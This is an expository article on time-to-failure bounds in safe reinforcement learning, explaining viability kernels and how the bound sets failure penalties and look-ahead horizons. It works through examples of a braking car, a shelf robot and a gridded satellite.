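# Time-to-failure bounds in safe reinforcement learning and their approximation by intervals

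## What the time to failure is: a car that brakes too late

In control theory and safe reinforcement learning, the time-to-failure bound is the largest number of time steps for which a system can delay a failure it can no longer avoid. For example, a car that starts to brake too close to a wall has not crashed yet, but good control can only delay the crash, not prevent it. Engineers need the bound to set the penalty that a learning program receives for failing, and to decide how many steps ahead the program has to look.

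Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes reinforcement learning as a class of methods for making decisions in sequence. At each step, an agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Training looks for the policy with the largest total reward, where a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller γ gives immediate rewards more weight relative to later ones, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains. For example, a reward 25 steps away keeps 7% of its value at γ = 0.9 and 78% at γ = 0.99.

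An agent that learns by trial and error will crash while learning what causes crashes. Safe reinforcement learning is meant to prevent crashes during training, or at least afterwards, which requires a precise notion of which states are dangerous.

### Viable and unviable states

The state is x, the action is u, and the state one step later is x′ = f(x, u). The same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. The designer specifies a failure set, which contains the states the system must never enter. Once the system enters one, the run counts as failed.

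A system outside the failure set may already be unable to avoid entering it, so checking at each step that it is still outside is not enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) illustrates this with two cars approaching a pedestrian. One still has room to slow down. The other has not hit anyone yet, but at its speed and distance it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes at once. Steven LaValle's textbook section *The region of inevitable collision* gives a more obvious example, a robotic vehicle driving at 100 km/h towards a large wall two metres away.

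A state is viable if some choice of actions avoids failure forever, whether or not the agent would find it. The viability kernel is the set of all viable states. States outside the kernel are unviable, which means every choice of actions from them ends in failure. States that have already failed are trivially unviable. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) uses a stricter set, the states from which the agent's current policy stays safe. This set always lies inside the viability kernel, and for a poor policy it may be much smaller.

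Different communities use different names for these states. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) calls them "unviable". Thomas and colleagues use "irrecoverable" for states that are doomed but have not yet failed. In robotics, Fraichard and Asama (2004) named them in the title of their paper, *Inevitable collision states*. The meaning of "safe" also varies. Thomas and colleagues reserve it for viable states, whereas *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for every state outside the failure set, including doomed ones.

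The underlying mathematics is viability theory, which dates from 1976 and rests on a theorem that Nagumo proved in 1942. Nagumo showed that a system moving continuously with velocity f(x) can stay inside a closed set exactly when, at every point of the set, the velocity is tangent to the set or points into it. Jean-Pierre Aubin's *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, lecture notes for a 1999 course, builds on this theorem and defines the continuous-time version of the time to failure as the longest time for which some path from x stays inside the permitted set. Aubin calls this the upper exit function, and also a state's "life expectation".

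### Three times that are easy to confuse

The car in this example can brake but cannot steer or reverse. Its state is its speed v and its gap d to a wall, and a negative gap means a crash. The brakes slow the car by at most 8 m/s². At full braking it stops after v/8 seconds and v²/16 metres, so it needs 2.5 s and 25 m from 20 m/s (72 km/h), but only 6.25 m from half that speed. The viability kernel is therefore the set of states with d ≥ v²/16. The zone in front of the wall where a crash is unavoidable grows with the square of the speed, which LaValle also shows for a simple moving particle.

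If the car is 45 m from the wall, moving at 20 m/s, and its policy is to coast and never brake, it crashes after 2.25 s. Traffic researchers call this duration the time-to-collision, a measure that *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces to Hayward in 1972.

The coasting car has much less time than that to start braking. After 1 s the gap is down to 25 m, and the car will crash unless it brakes fully at that moment, so its time to brake is 1 s. If the car can also steer or accelerate to avoid the crash, the corresponding quantity is the time to react. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines this as the latest moment at which at least one manoeuvre from a given list still avoids the collision, and sets it to minus infinity if none does. Any error from an incomplete list makes the result too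 early, never too late, provided that the traffic prediction is right and the car can carry out the manoeuvres. The second condition is a problem in practice. *Safety Metric Aware Trajectory Repairing for Automated Driving* (2024) objects that earlier estimates assumed a fixed escape such as full braking, which is not what the vehicle's controller will do, and instead bases the calculation on a path that the controller can follow.

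The time to failure T(x) is the step at which failure occurs when the actions delay it for as long as possible. For the car at 45 m, T(x) is infinite because the car can still stop. T(x) becomes finite only once it is too late to react.

A car that is 20 m from the wall at 20 m/s can no longer avoid a crash. It had to start braking by the 25 m mark, which it passed a quarter of a second ago. If it coasts, it crashes after 1 s. If it brakes fully, it covers 20t − 4t² metres in t seconds, so it hits the wall at t ≈ 1.38 s, at about 9 m/s. Full braking delays the crash the longest, because with any gentler braking the car would be closer to the wall at every moment. With steps of 0.1 s, the car has covered 19.24 m after 13 steps and would have covered 20.16 m after 14, so T(x) = 14.

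| Gap at 20 m/s | Coasting crashes after | Time left to start braking | Longest possible delay, T(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 2.25 s | 1 s | infinite |
| 20 m | 1 s | none | 1.38 s, or 14 steps |

In the literature, "time to failure" can refer to more than one column of this table. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for how long one particular controller lasts, and later assumes a bound on the time to failure that must hold whatever the controller does. Only the second use concerns T(x). T(x) depends only on the dynamics and the failure set, so changing the rewards or the training doesn't affect it, whereas a policy's lifespan changes as the agent learns.

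### Working backwards from failure

For the car, T(x) follows from school physics. A recursion on sets finds it for a general system. K_0 is the set of all states that have not failed, and K_(n+1) is the set of states in K_n from which some action leads into K_n. So K_1 contains the states that can get through one more step without failing, K_2 contains those that can get through two, and so on. T(x) is the first n for which x is not in K_n. A failed state is not in K_0, so its time to failure is zero.

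Applied to the braking car, each round pushes the smallest acceptable gap further from the wall:

| Round n | Smallest gap in K_n at 20 m/s | Smallest gap in K_n at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 0 m |
| 1 | 1.96 m | 0.96 m |
| 5 | 9.00 m | 4.00 m |
| 10 | 16.00 m | 6.00 m |
| 13 | 19.24 m | 6.25 m |
| 14 | 20.16 m | 6.25 m |
| 20 | 24.00 m | 6.25 m |
| 25 | 25.00 m | 6.25 m |
| 26 | 25.00 m | 6.25 m |

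The car at 20 m and 20 m/s drops out in round 14, which matches the direct calculation. For speeds up to 20 m/s, nothing changes after round 25.

In *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models*, Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues (2009) use the same recursion for fisheries. They point out that the recursion is complete once two successive sets agree, and that this set is the viability kernel. Every state in the kernel has an action that leads back into it, so the system can stay there for ever. The fishery in their model has to keep two species above minimum stocks while the boats bring in a minimum catch. Under certain conditions on how fast the stocks grow, the recursion stops after one round, so a stock that is bound to fall below its limit does so at the next time step.

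Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, run a variant of the recursion on a grid. It discards pairs of states and actions, then any state with no actions left. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the recursion to learn from recorded data. At each round, they train a neural network to recognise the states that remain.

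If the sets never stop shrinking, the states that survive every round include the whole kernel, because no viable state ever drops out, but they may include others as well. Suppose that in some state the agent may name any whole number and then fails after that many steps. It can postpone failure beyond any given round, so the recursion never removes that state, yet every number it could name ends in failure. Wang and Zhang prove that such cases cannot arise if the set of non-failed states is closed, the set of actions is closed and bounded, and the next state depends continuously on the state and the action. (Their theorem also covers systems with chance, with a suitable version of continuity.) The example violates these conditions because the whole numbers are unbounded. Brakes and motors have limits, so the condition on actions is usually easy to meet in engineering. Continuity is harder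 to guarantee, for instance in a robot whose foot strikes the ground.

### One number for all unviable states

The time-to-failure bound T_f is a single number that T(x) does not exceed for any unviable state x. The tightest such bound is the supremum of T(x) over all unviable states. Massiani and colleagues assume that the system has such a bound. Thomas and colleagues make essentially the same assumption but call the bound H*. They assume that from any irrecoverable state, every sequence of H* actions leads to a safety violation.

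For the car, T_f = 25 works for all speeds up to 20 m/s. Full braking stops the car within 25 steps from any such speed. If it has not hit the wall by then, it can stay where it is and never hit it, so its starting state was viable. An unviable state must therefore lead to a crash within 25 steps. No smaller value works, because a car at 20 m/s with a gap of at least 24.96 m but less than 25 m does not hit the wall until step 25.

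Thomas and colleagues make the same point about their car and pedestrian, that nobody has to plan further ahead than the time it takes to stop. But the bound holds only for a particular speed range, set of brakes and step length. At 40 m/s the car takes 5 s to stop, and the bound rises to 50 steps. At the original speed, it also rises to 50 if the road is slippery enough to halve the braking, or if the designer halves the step length.

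Few systems have anything as convenient as a stopping time. LaValle describes a small aeroplane that cannot stop and flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. Possibly no action avoids a collision, but the aeroplane may fly for a long time before it crashes, and T_f depends on the cave. At the other extreme, Massiani and colleagues give an example with one viable state and one failed state, where T_f = 0 because the system fails as soon as it leaves the viable state.

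A finite T_f does not always exist. Aubin proves that the time to failure has a finite upper limit on any closed and bounded set of states that lies entirely outside the viability kernel. But the set of all unviable states usually comes arbitrarily close to the kernel, and then the theorem does not apply to it. In the car example, the time to failure stays below 2.5 s even right next to the kernel. In other systems it grows without limit near the kernel, although each unviable state still fails in finite time.

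When a finite T_f does exist, checking whether a state can avoid failure forever requires looking only T_f steps ahead. Any state that can get through T_f steps without failing is viable, because no unviable state lasts that long. The set K_n in the recursion is therefore already the viability kernel at n = T_f.

Safe reinforcement learning uses the bound T_f in several ways. Massiani et al. and Thomas et al. use it to make the penalty for failing large enough to deter the agent even after T_f steps of discounting. A planner can look ahead T_f steps, since a correct prediction over that many steps reveals every failure that has become unavoidable. T_f also helps to decide when to call a backup policy, a reserve controller that returns the system to safety, because it must be called while the state is still viable. Existing methods enforce this last condition in different ways. *RECREG* (2026)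 lets the ordinary policy act only while the backup policy could still keep the risk of failure within a set limit, and *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restricts each action so that a safe return over a fixed horizon remains available.

### Bounds from above and from below

The recursion takes more computation as the number of state variables grows, so computing T(x) exactly is impractical for most systems. The practical aim is to find lower and upper bounds that are as close together as possible. The two bounds need quite different evidence.

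An upper bound such as T(x) ≤ 25 means that every possible sequence of actions leads to failure by step 25, so a proof has to cover all of them. A lower bound such as T(x) > 11 means that at least one sequence gets through 11 steps without failing, so a single example is enough to prove it. For instance, if the car at 20 m brakes at half strength, 4 m/s², it hits the wall during the 12th step, so T(x) > 11. The stopping time, together with the fact that 20 m is less than the stopping distance, proves T(x) ≤ 25. The true value is 14.

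Bounds on T_f are harder to get. An upper bound must hold for every unviable state. One long-lasting state is enough for a lower bound, but only with a proof that it is unviable. A simulated robot that stays upright for a thousand steps may have started from a viable state, in which case its run gives no information about T_f.

Ocaña Anaya and colleagues set out a similar enclosure for the viability kernel. Each K_n contains the kernel, so a state outside K_n certainly fails within n steps. The kernel in turn contains every controlled invariant set that has no failed state in it. A controlled invariant set is one that suitable actions can keep the system inside for ever. For the car, the states with d ≥ v²/8 form such a set, because half braking is enough to stop in that distance. This proves that a car driving at 20 m/s is viable at 50 m or more from the wall, but it leaves the stretch between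 25 m and 50 m undecided, although the car is viable there too.

For penalties and look-ahead distances, the upper bound on T_f is the one that matters, because a value that is too low removes the guarantee. For example, if a car is 24 m from the wall at 20 m/s, a planner that looks only 15 steps ahead finds a sequence of actions without a crash and raises no alarm, although the car hits the wall on step 21 even under full braking. A loose upper bound keeps the guarantee but may be of little use. Thomas and colleagues warn that the errors of a learned model compound as the prediction gets longer, and Massiani and colleagues warn that an arbitrarily large penalty can lead to poor exploration or numerical trouble.

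## A robot on a shelf: how the bound sets the penalty for failure

The simplest way to keep a learning agent out of the failure set is to subtract a large penalty from its reward when it fails. Designers usually choose the size of the penalty by intuition. Massiani and colleagues worked out how large it has to be, using a robot that drives along a shelf as an example.

The shelf runs from a ledge at x = 0 to a far end at x = L, and the robot can drive in either direction at speed v. If it crosses the ledge, it falls for a time T_f, hits the floor and breaks. Nothing it does while falling can change this, so T_f is the time-to-failure bound. The robot should drive to the far end, but the reward function is deliberately designed to make falling attractive. The robot loses 1 per second on the shelf, gains 1 per second while falling, and gets nothing once it is at the far end or on the floor.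 The penalty p, applied once when the robot hits the floor, has to outweigh the incentive to fall.

Time is continuous in this example, so a reward t seconds away has the weight e^(−t/τ), where a larger τ means a more far-sighted agent. Take a shelf of length 1, a speed of 0.2 and τ = 1. A robot at the ledge can drive to the far end, which takes 5 seconds and costs 1 − e^(−5), or about 0.99 after discounting. Or it can fall, which earns 1 − e^(−T_f) and costs p·e^(−T_f). Falling is the worse choice when

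p > (2 − e^(−5))·e^(T_f) − 1.

The smallest safe penalty is therefore about 4.4 if the fall takes 1 second, and about 295 if it takes 5. The longer fall earns only slightly more reward, but its penalty has to be much larger because a penalty 5 seconds away counts for less than 1% of its full value.

| Duration of the fall, T_f | Smallest safe penalty, τ = 1 | Smallest safe penalty, τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
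| 1 s | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 2 s | 13.7 | 7.2 |
| 5 s | 295 | 17.2 |
| 10 s | 43,900 | 55.3 |

When the fall is long, a far-sighted agent needs a much smaller penalty than a short-sighted one. When the fall is short, the penalty may need to be slightly larger, because a far-sighted agent also gives more weight to the 5 seconds of driving. Without discounting, the total reward is −5 for driving and 1 for a one-second fall before the penalty, so the penalty must exceed 6.

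### The general threshold

Massiani and colleagues prove that a suitable penalty exists for any system with a finite T_f. If the penalty exceeds some finite threshold p*, every optimal controller is safe, meaning it never leaves the viability kernel if it starts there. It also collects as much reward as any safe controller can. Raising the penalty further changes neither property, because a controller that never fails never incurs the penalty.

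For a system that moves in steps, the proof compares the best that can happen outside the kernel with the worst that can happen inside.

Let R_out be the largest reward available in any unviable state. An agent in such a state collects at most R_out at each of T_f + 1 steps, counting the one at which it fails. It pays p at step T_f at the latest, so the penalty costs it at least p·γ^(T_f). The value of an unviable state is therefore at most

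R_out·(1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1 − γ) − p·γ^(T_f).

Let V_in be the lowest value of any viable state when the agent follows the best safe policy. Unlike the value outside the kernel, V_in does not depend on p.

Now consider an agent in a viable state with one action that leaves the kernel and one that stays. Let R_leave be the largest reward for a step that ends outside the kernel, and R_stay the smallest for a step that ends inside. Leaving is worth at most R_leave plus γ times the expression above. Staying safely is worth at least R_stay + γ·V_in. Staying wins if p is greater than

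p* = [R_out·(1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay)/γ − V_in] / γ^(T_f).

This threshold is often higher than necessary, because the largest reward, the worst viable state and the longest delay rarely occur together. They do occur together in the shelf example, and the continuous-time version of the formula gives the smallest safe penalty exactly. The threshold depends on the rewards as well as the dynamics. If all rewards are zero, p* is zero and any positive penalty works. Massiani and colleagues' satellite example shows that badly placed rewards can raise the threshold.

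The formula needs R_out to be zero or positive, a condition that Massiani and colleagues do not state. If R_out is negative, an agent that fails early collects fewer losses, so adding up R_out over all T_f + 1 steps does not give an upper limit on the reward, and the formula can give too low a threshold.

For example, suppose that γ = 0.9 and T_f = 5, that the reward is −0.5 for each step inside the kernel and −1 for each step outside, and that one action leads from the kernel straight into failure. The formula gives p* ≈ 0.53. With p = 1, which exceeds p*, the direct route to failure has a return of −0.5 − 0.9 × (1 + 1) = −2.3, while staying in the kernel forever has a return of −5. The optimal controller therefore takes the direct route to failure, and does so for any penalty below 4. Replacing a negative R_out with zero in the formula restores the guarantee, here with a threshold of about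 8.5.

### Paying once and paying for ever

Thomas and colleagues use the same comparison but a different penalty. In their version, a failed agent stays in the failed state and is penalized by C at every step from then on.

Let r_max and r_min be the largest and smallest ordinary rewards. After an unsafe action, the agent collects at most r_max for H steps and then pays C for ever, which is worth at most

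[r_max·(1 − γ^H) − C·γ^H]/(1 − γ).

After a safe action, it can avoid failure for ever and so earns at least r_min at every step, or r_min/(1 − γ) in total. The safe action is better if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

This rule needs less information than the threshold p* because it uses only the range of the rewards, not which of them lie inside the kernel. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, it gives the following values.

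| Steps until failure, H | Smallest C | Equivalent single payment, C/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 2.3 million |

The published proof is off by one step. Thomas and colleagues define their bound H* as the longest possible delay before failure, counted from the unviable state that an unsafe action leads to, but in the proof they count H* steps from the unsafe action itself. Failure can come one step later than the proof allows, so the safe choice is H = T_f + 1.

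With this correction, the two penalty formulas agree. If T_f = 10, the rewards and discount factor are the same, and the worst viable state has value zero, the formula for p* gives a single penalty of 12.7. The rule for C gives 0.117, which is equivalent to a single penalty of 11.7 when applied at every step forever. The difference of 1 is the ordinary reward that Massiani and colleagues' agent can still collect at the step where it fails. If a designer applied the 0.117 only once, the penalty would be too small by a factor of about a hundred.

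### Estimating too high or too low

Designers rarely know T_f exactly, so they have to use an estimate in the formula. As with the look-ahead distance, the guarantee still holds if the estimate is too high but may not if it is too low.

Suppose the designer of the shelf robot believes that the fall takes 1 second and sets p = 5, but the fall takes 5 seconds. At the ledge, falling then has a value of about +0.96 and driving to the far end about −0.99. The optimal controller drives off the ledge from any starting point in the 57% of the shelf nearest the ledge. If the designer instead overestimates the fall time and sets p = 295 for a fall of 1 second, the optimal controller drives to the far end, as it would with p = 5.

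An estimate can also go out of date. For example, when the braking car reaches a slippery road, its bound doubles to 50 steps. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, C must then be about 215 instead of 14 under the rule.

The formulas often give a larger penalty than the system needs, so an underestimate does not always cause failure, but it does leave the designer without a proof of safety.

Choosing an enormous penalty without regard to T_f can cause problems, because the theorem describes optimal controllers and a learning program still has to find one. Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, for the numerical and exploration reasons already mentioned. They also point out that their proof does not apply to neural networks. Adjusting a network's estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others, so a huge penalty outside the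 kernel can distort the values inside. Whether a finite penalty guarantees safety in that case is an open question.

Other researchers report similar problems with large penalties. *CSPO* (2026) warns that large penalty coefficients can make the gradient estimates in deep reinforcement learning noisier and the resulting behaviour too cautious. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) trained agents to cross a small grid containing lava and found that larger penalties for touching the lava slowed learning. Thomas and colleagues saw the same trade-off between safety and learning speed in their simulated robots.

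Nangue Tasse and colleagues look for the smallest penalty that makes an agent as safe as it can be in tasks without discounting. They use the task's "diameter" instead of T_f. The diameter is the longest expected time that any policy which eventually finishes takes to reach an end state, safe or unsafe. In a deterministic task, the penalty is the diameter times the difference between the largest and smallest rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a diameter of 1,000, the penalty is 1,000, compared with the 2.3 million in the table above. The penalty grows in proportion to time here because, without discounting, a late failure counts as much as an early one. The diameter is as hard to compute as T_f, so their algorithm instead uses the difference between the highest and lowest values the agent has learned so far. This estimate starts at zero, so the penalty may be too small early in training.

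In practice, many penalties are not derived from a formula. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* sets the penalty for its comparison agents to 1 in one version and 1,000 in another. *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes the usual penalty as either a fixed value chosen by hand or one that the algorithm adjusts during training, and notes that neither guarantees a policy free of violations. Such penalties can still work well. Massiani and colleagues cite a 2019 OpenAI benchmark in which penalty methods did better than Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm designed for safety constraints.

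### When some risk is acceptable

The theorem applies when the agent must never fail. If the designer accepts a small risk in exchange for more reward, a penalty may not be able to express that trade-off. Massiani and colleagues show why with their system of one viable state and one failed state. The agent can stay, which earns nothing, or leave, which earns a reward but leads to immediate failure. Let θ be the probability that it leaves. With γ = 0.1, its expected return and discounted risk are both 0.1θ. The designer allows a discounted risk of 0.01, so the best permitted policy leaves with probability 0.1.

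With a penalty p, the return becomes 0.1θ(1 − 0.1p). The agent does best by always leaving if p is below 10 and by never leaving if p is above 10. At exactly 10, every value of θ earns the same return, so the learning program may settle on always failing as easily as on the permitted 10%. No penalty therefore singles out the policy the designer wants. Penalties also need different treatment when chance affects the system itself, since even the best action may then carry some risk.

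### Charging at the point of no return

The penalty has to be large because it comes long after the mistake. Massiani and colleagues conclude from this that, if one doomed state leads to another, the designer should penalise the earlier one. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly criticises most existing methods for imposing a penalty only after a violation, which often makes training unstable.

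*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) takes this idea to its limit with a method called PAINT. The method deals with irreversible states, which the agent cannot leave without outside help, for example after a robot arm has pushed an object off the table. Such a state need not lead to failure in the sense used so far, but the argument works for any set of states that the agent cannot leave, including unviable ones. Starting with the step that enters such a state, the agent receives r_min − ε at every step, slightly less than the worst ordinary reward.

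In a deterministic system, any ε above zero is enough. Entering an irreversible state has a value of exactly (r_min − ε)/(1 − γ). An action that avoids it earns at least r_min now and at least r_min − ε at every later step, so its value is higher by at least ε. T_f does not appear because there is no delay to offset. With H = 0, the rule for C reduces to C > −r_min, which is the same condition.

Someone has to label the irreversible states. Xie and colleagues reduce this work by noting that once the agent enters an irreversible state, all its later states are irreversible too. The labeler therefore only has to find where the change occurs, by checking the middle of the recorded run, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. In a simulated maze with trenches, this took an average of 3,260 labels for 200,000 states, or about eight for each run of 500 steps. A classifier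 trained on the labels then predicts which new states are irreversible, and the agent requests a reset when the classifier predicts that it is stuck.

Errors in the classifier weaken the guarantee considerably. If its output is wrong by at most δ in any state, Xie and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's return is at most 2δ(r_max − r_min + ε)/(1 − γ)² below that of the best policy. At γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, that is about 20,000δ. Total returns can differ by only about 100, so the bound is uninformative once δ reaches 0.005. The experiments went better than the bound suggests. In the maze, the classifier wrongly marked large reversible areas as irreversible, but the agent didn't need to visit them.

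How well PAINT substitutes for T_f depends on how easy the states are to recognise. It is easy to see that a mug has fallen off a table, but much harder to see that a car travelling at 20 m/s became unable to stop a quarter of a second ago. Labelling that state correctly requires knowing the viability kernel, and computing the kernel recursively may take up to T_f rounds.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) avoids both the penalty and the labels. The agent learns a separate safety value, based on how close its current policy will come to failure, and uses it as a cap on the value of the task. A large task reward then cannot compensate for a low safety value. In simulated control tasks, the trained agents had almost no safety violations. But the designer still has to scale the safety margin to match the task rewards.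 The safety value is also discounted, so it identifies the safe states exactly only as γ approaches 1, and distant failures remain a problem.

### Agents that keep some randomness

Many learning algorithms, including the widely used soft actor-critic, also reward the agent for acting unpredictably. They add a bonus for the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices over the available actions. A parameter called the temperature sets the size of the bonus. The bonus helps the agent explore, but it conflicts with the theorem about penalties. An optimal policy with this bonus gives every action some probability, including unsafe ones, so no finite penalty makes it completely safe.

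*Viability of Future Actions* proves two weaker guarantees. A sufficiently large penalty makes the probability of each unsafe action as small as the designer likes. Above a finite penalty, the most probable action in every viable state is safe, so an agent that always takes that action after training never fails. The penalty the proof requires grows in proportion to the temperature. Making unsafe actions ten times rarer adds only a fixed amount to this penalty, but a long delay before failure still requires a large one. If the agent is penalized only on failure, the minimum penalty grows exponentially with the longest run through doomed states.

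The entropy bonus also has an advantage, because it tends to keep the agent away from the edge of the kernel, where fewer safe actions mean less entropy. In one experiment, the reward encouraged the agent to lean a simulated pendulum towards 40°, further than its motor could hold. The agent received a penalty of 90 if the pendulum tipped to 90° or beyond. After training, the researchers added random disturbances of up to half the motor's maximum torque. Agents trained at a temperature of 0.1 kept the pendulum up in 16% of the tests, and those trained at 0.9 did so in all of them. On a simulated one-legged hopping robot, with disturbances of the same relative size, the success rate rose from 31% to 95%.

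These results are experimental, and the paper leaves a theory of this robustness to future work. However, some of the hopping robots trained at high temperatures learned to stand still. In a grid world with a cliff, raising the temperature while keeping the penalty fixed eventually made falling likely again, so a designer who raises the temperature also has to raise the penalty. Ending the run at failure helps a little, because the agent loses the entropy bonuses it would have collected afterwards, and this loss grows with the temperature.

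## A satellite on a grid: exact computation and what it costs

When a system has finitely many states and actions, a computer can find T(x) exactly for every state. A continuous system has infinitely many states, so engineers first replace the range of each variable with a grid of values. Massiani and colleagues do this for a simplified satellite with two state variables, its distance x₁ from a planet and its speed x₂ away from it. A thruster adds an acceleration u between −1 and 1, and the total acceleration is

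−10/x₁² + 0.01·x₁ + u.

The first term is gravity and the second is the outward effect of the orbital motion. They cancel at x₁ = 10, where the satellite can stay without using its thruster. The satellite fails if its distance falls to 1, where it crashes, or reaches 15, where it loses radio contact.

The outer limit resembles the wall in the car example, because the thruster can always stop the satellite if it fires early enough. Near the planet, below a distance of about 3.11, gravity is stronger than full outward thrust, so a satellite at rest there falls however the thruster is used.

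The grid has 401 distances from 0 to 16 and 301 speeds from −5 to 7, which makes 120,701 points. Each step lasts one second, during which the thrust stays constant.

### Marking the doomed states

On a grid, the backward recursion from the car example becomes a short program. The program first computes the next grid point for each point and thrust setting, rounding where necessary, and stores the results in a table. It marks every failed point with 0. In sweep n, it marks an unmarked point with n if every thrust setting leads to a point that was marked before the sweep began. It stops after the first sweep that marks nothing. The mark on a point is then its T(x), the unmarked points are viable, and the largest mark is T_f.

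Liniger and Lygeros (2017) point out in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* that the program always stops on a finite grid. Every sweep except the last marks at least one point, and the grid has finitely many points. Each sweep needs at most one table lookup per point and thrust setting. For the satellite, with 21 thrust settings, that is about 2.5 million lookups, which take a modern computer a fraction of a second. A faster version keeps a count, for each point, of the thrust settings that still lead to unmarked points. It works backwards from newly marked points and lowers the counts, so it handles each pair of point and setting only once.

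The size of the grid also gives a useless upper bound on T_f without any computation. About 105,000 of the satellite's grid points lie outside the failure set, so T_f cannot exceed about that many steps. At the discount factor of 0.6 that Massiani and colleagues use, the penalty for a delay of that length would have more than 23,000 digits.

### An estimate of T_f from the penalties

Massiani and colleagues used value iteration instead of marking the states in this way. Value iteration repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of the states one step later. They used it to find how large the penalty had to be for different rewards.

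If the satellite earns 1 for resting exactly at distance 10 and nothing elsewhere, any penalty works, because it can reach that point from every viable state and no doomed state earns anything. If it instead earns 1 anywhere between 9 and 11, whatever its speed, a satellite that passes through this band too fast to stop before 15 also collects the reward, and the penalty has to be 111. Another reward design subtracts 1 whenever the speed is 2 or more in either direction, and subtracts u² for using the thruster. Staying safe can then lose more reward than failing, so the penalty has to be 136.

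Massiani and colleagues do not report T_f for this grid, but their threshold formula and the smallest safe penalty give a lower bound. For the reward between 9 and 11, R_out and R_leave are 1, R_stay is 0 and V_in is at least 0, so the formula gives a threshold of at most 87.8 for T_f = 6 and at most 147.3 for T_f = 7. If every doomed state failed within 6 steps, a penalty of 88 would be enough. T_f is therefore at least 7, provided that 111 is the smallest safe penalty. The same calculation gives a T_f of at least 6 for the design with the penalty of 136, where the satellite can never lose more than 5 in total without failing.

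A third setting suggests a somewhat longer delay. With no rewards and a penalty of 1, an agent in a doomed state does best by delaying failure as long as possible. The state's value is then −0.6^T(x), while every viable state has value 0. Massiani and colleagues report that any cut-off between −0.0054 and 0 separates the viable states from the others. Since 0.0054 lies between 0.6^10 and 0.6^11, the longest delay is probably around ten steps. This estimate is rough, because one would expect a pure grid calculation to give an exact power of 0.6, and 0.0054 isn't one.

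### Growth with the number of variables

A grid is easy to handle with two variables, but the number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values per variable, a grid has 10,000 points for two variables and 10^12 for six. At one byte per point, the six-variable grid would take a terabyte to store. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of points by 4 in two dimensions and by 64 in six.

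Liniger and Lygeros computed viability kernels for miniature race cars on a track 37 cm wide. Their planning model has four state variables: two for position, one for heading and one for the current combination of speed and turning rate. A grid with points 4 cm apart had 65.5 million points, and one with points 3 cm apart had 157 million. The ordinary recursion took 5 hours on the coarser grid and 12 hours on the finer one. A more cautious version, which allows for the grid's error, took almost two days and 4.6 days respectively. The computation only has to run once per track. The planner could then discard any path that left the kernel, which cut its typical computing time per decision from 44 milliseconds to about 1 millisecond.

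Kaynama and Oishi (2013), in *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel*, called grid methods impractical above three or four variables. They instead split certain linear systems into smaller parts, compute a kernel for each and combine the results, which they demonstrate on a six-variable system. The split is safe only if the parts do not need conflicting values of the same action. Their counterexample has two variables that must stay between −1 and 1, where the first changes at the rate x₁ + u and the second at the rate x₂ − u, with u between −1 and 1. When both variables are at 1, the first needs u = −1 and the second needs u = +1, so the whole system is about to fail even though each part is viable alone.

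### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds the same boundary between viable and unviable states, but it gives each state a number instead of a yes-or-no answer. The designer chooses a function ℓ(x) that is positive outside the failure set and zero or negative inside it, usually the signed distance to the set's edge. The value V(x) is the smallest ℓ the system reaches, starting from x, when it acts to keep that minimum as large as possible. If V(x) is positive, the system can avoid failure forever, and V(x) is its safety margin.

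For the braking car, ℓ is the gap to the wall and V = d − v²/16 is the gap left when the car has stopped. At 20 m/s, V is +20 m for a gap of 45 m and −5 m for a gap of 20 m, where the car would need another 5 m beyond the wall to stop.

For a system that moves in steps, the computation starts from V_0 = ℓ and repeats

V_(n+1)(x) = min{ℓ(x), max over u of V_n(f(x, u))}.

V_n(x) is the best margin the system can keep over n steps, so it is positive exactly when x belongs to K_n. T(x) is therefore the first n at which V_n(x) is no longer positive. The final V alone does not give T(x), so a program that needs it has to record the step at which each value stops being positive.

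In continuous time, the recursion becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, a partial differential equation that gives the method its name. Standard software solves it on a grid, so the computation grows with dimension in the same way. The solution measures how close each state is to failure, which can be used to decide when a backup controller should take over.

### What happens between the grid points

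The marks are exact for the grid, but the real system moves between the grid points. Massiani and colleagues note that the continuous satellite system has no finite T_f. At a distance of about 3.11, full outward thrust balances gravity. A satellite slightly closer to the planet falls, but very slowly at first. Each time the initial offset becomes ten times smaller, the fall takes about 2.8 seconds longer, so it can take arbitrarily long. The grid has a finite T_f only because it has no points arbitrarily close to the balance point. A grid ten times finer would add about three steps to T_f and make the penalty from the formula about four times larger.

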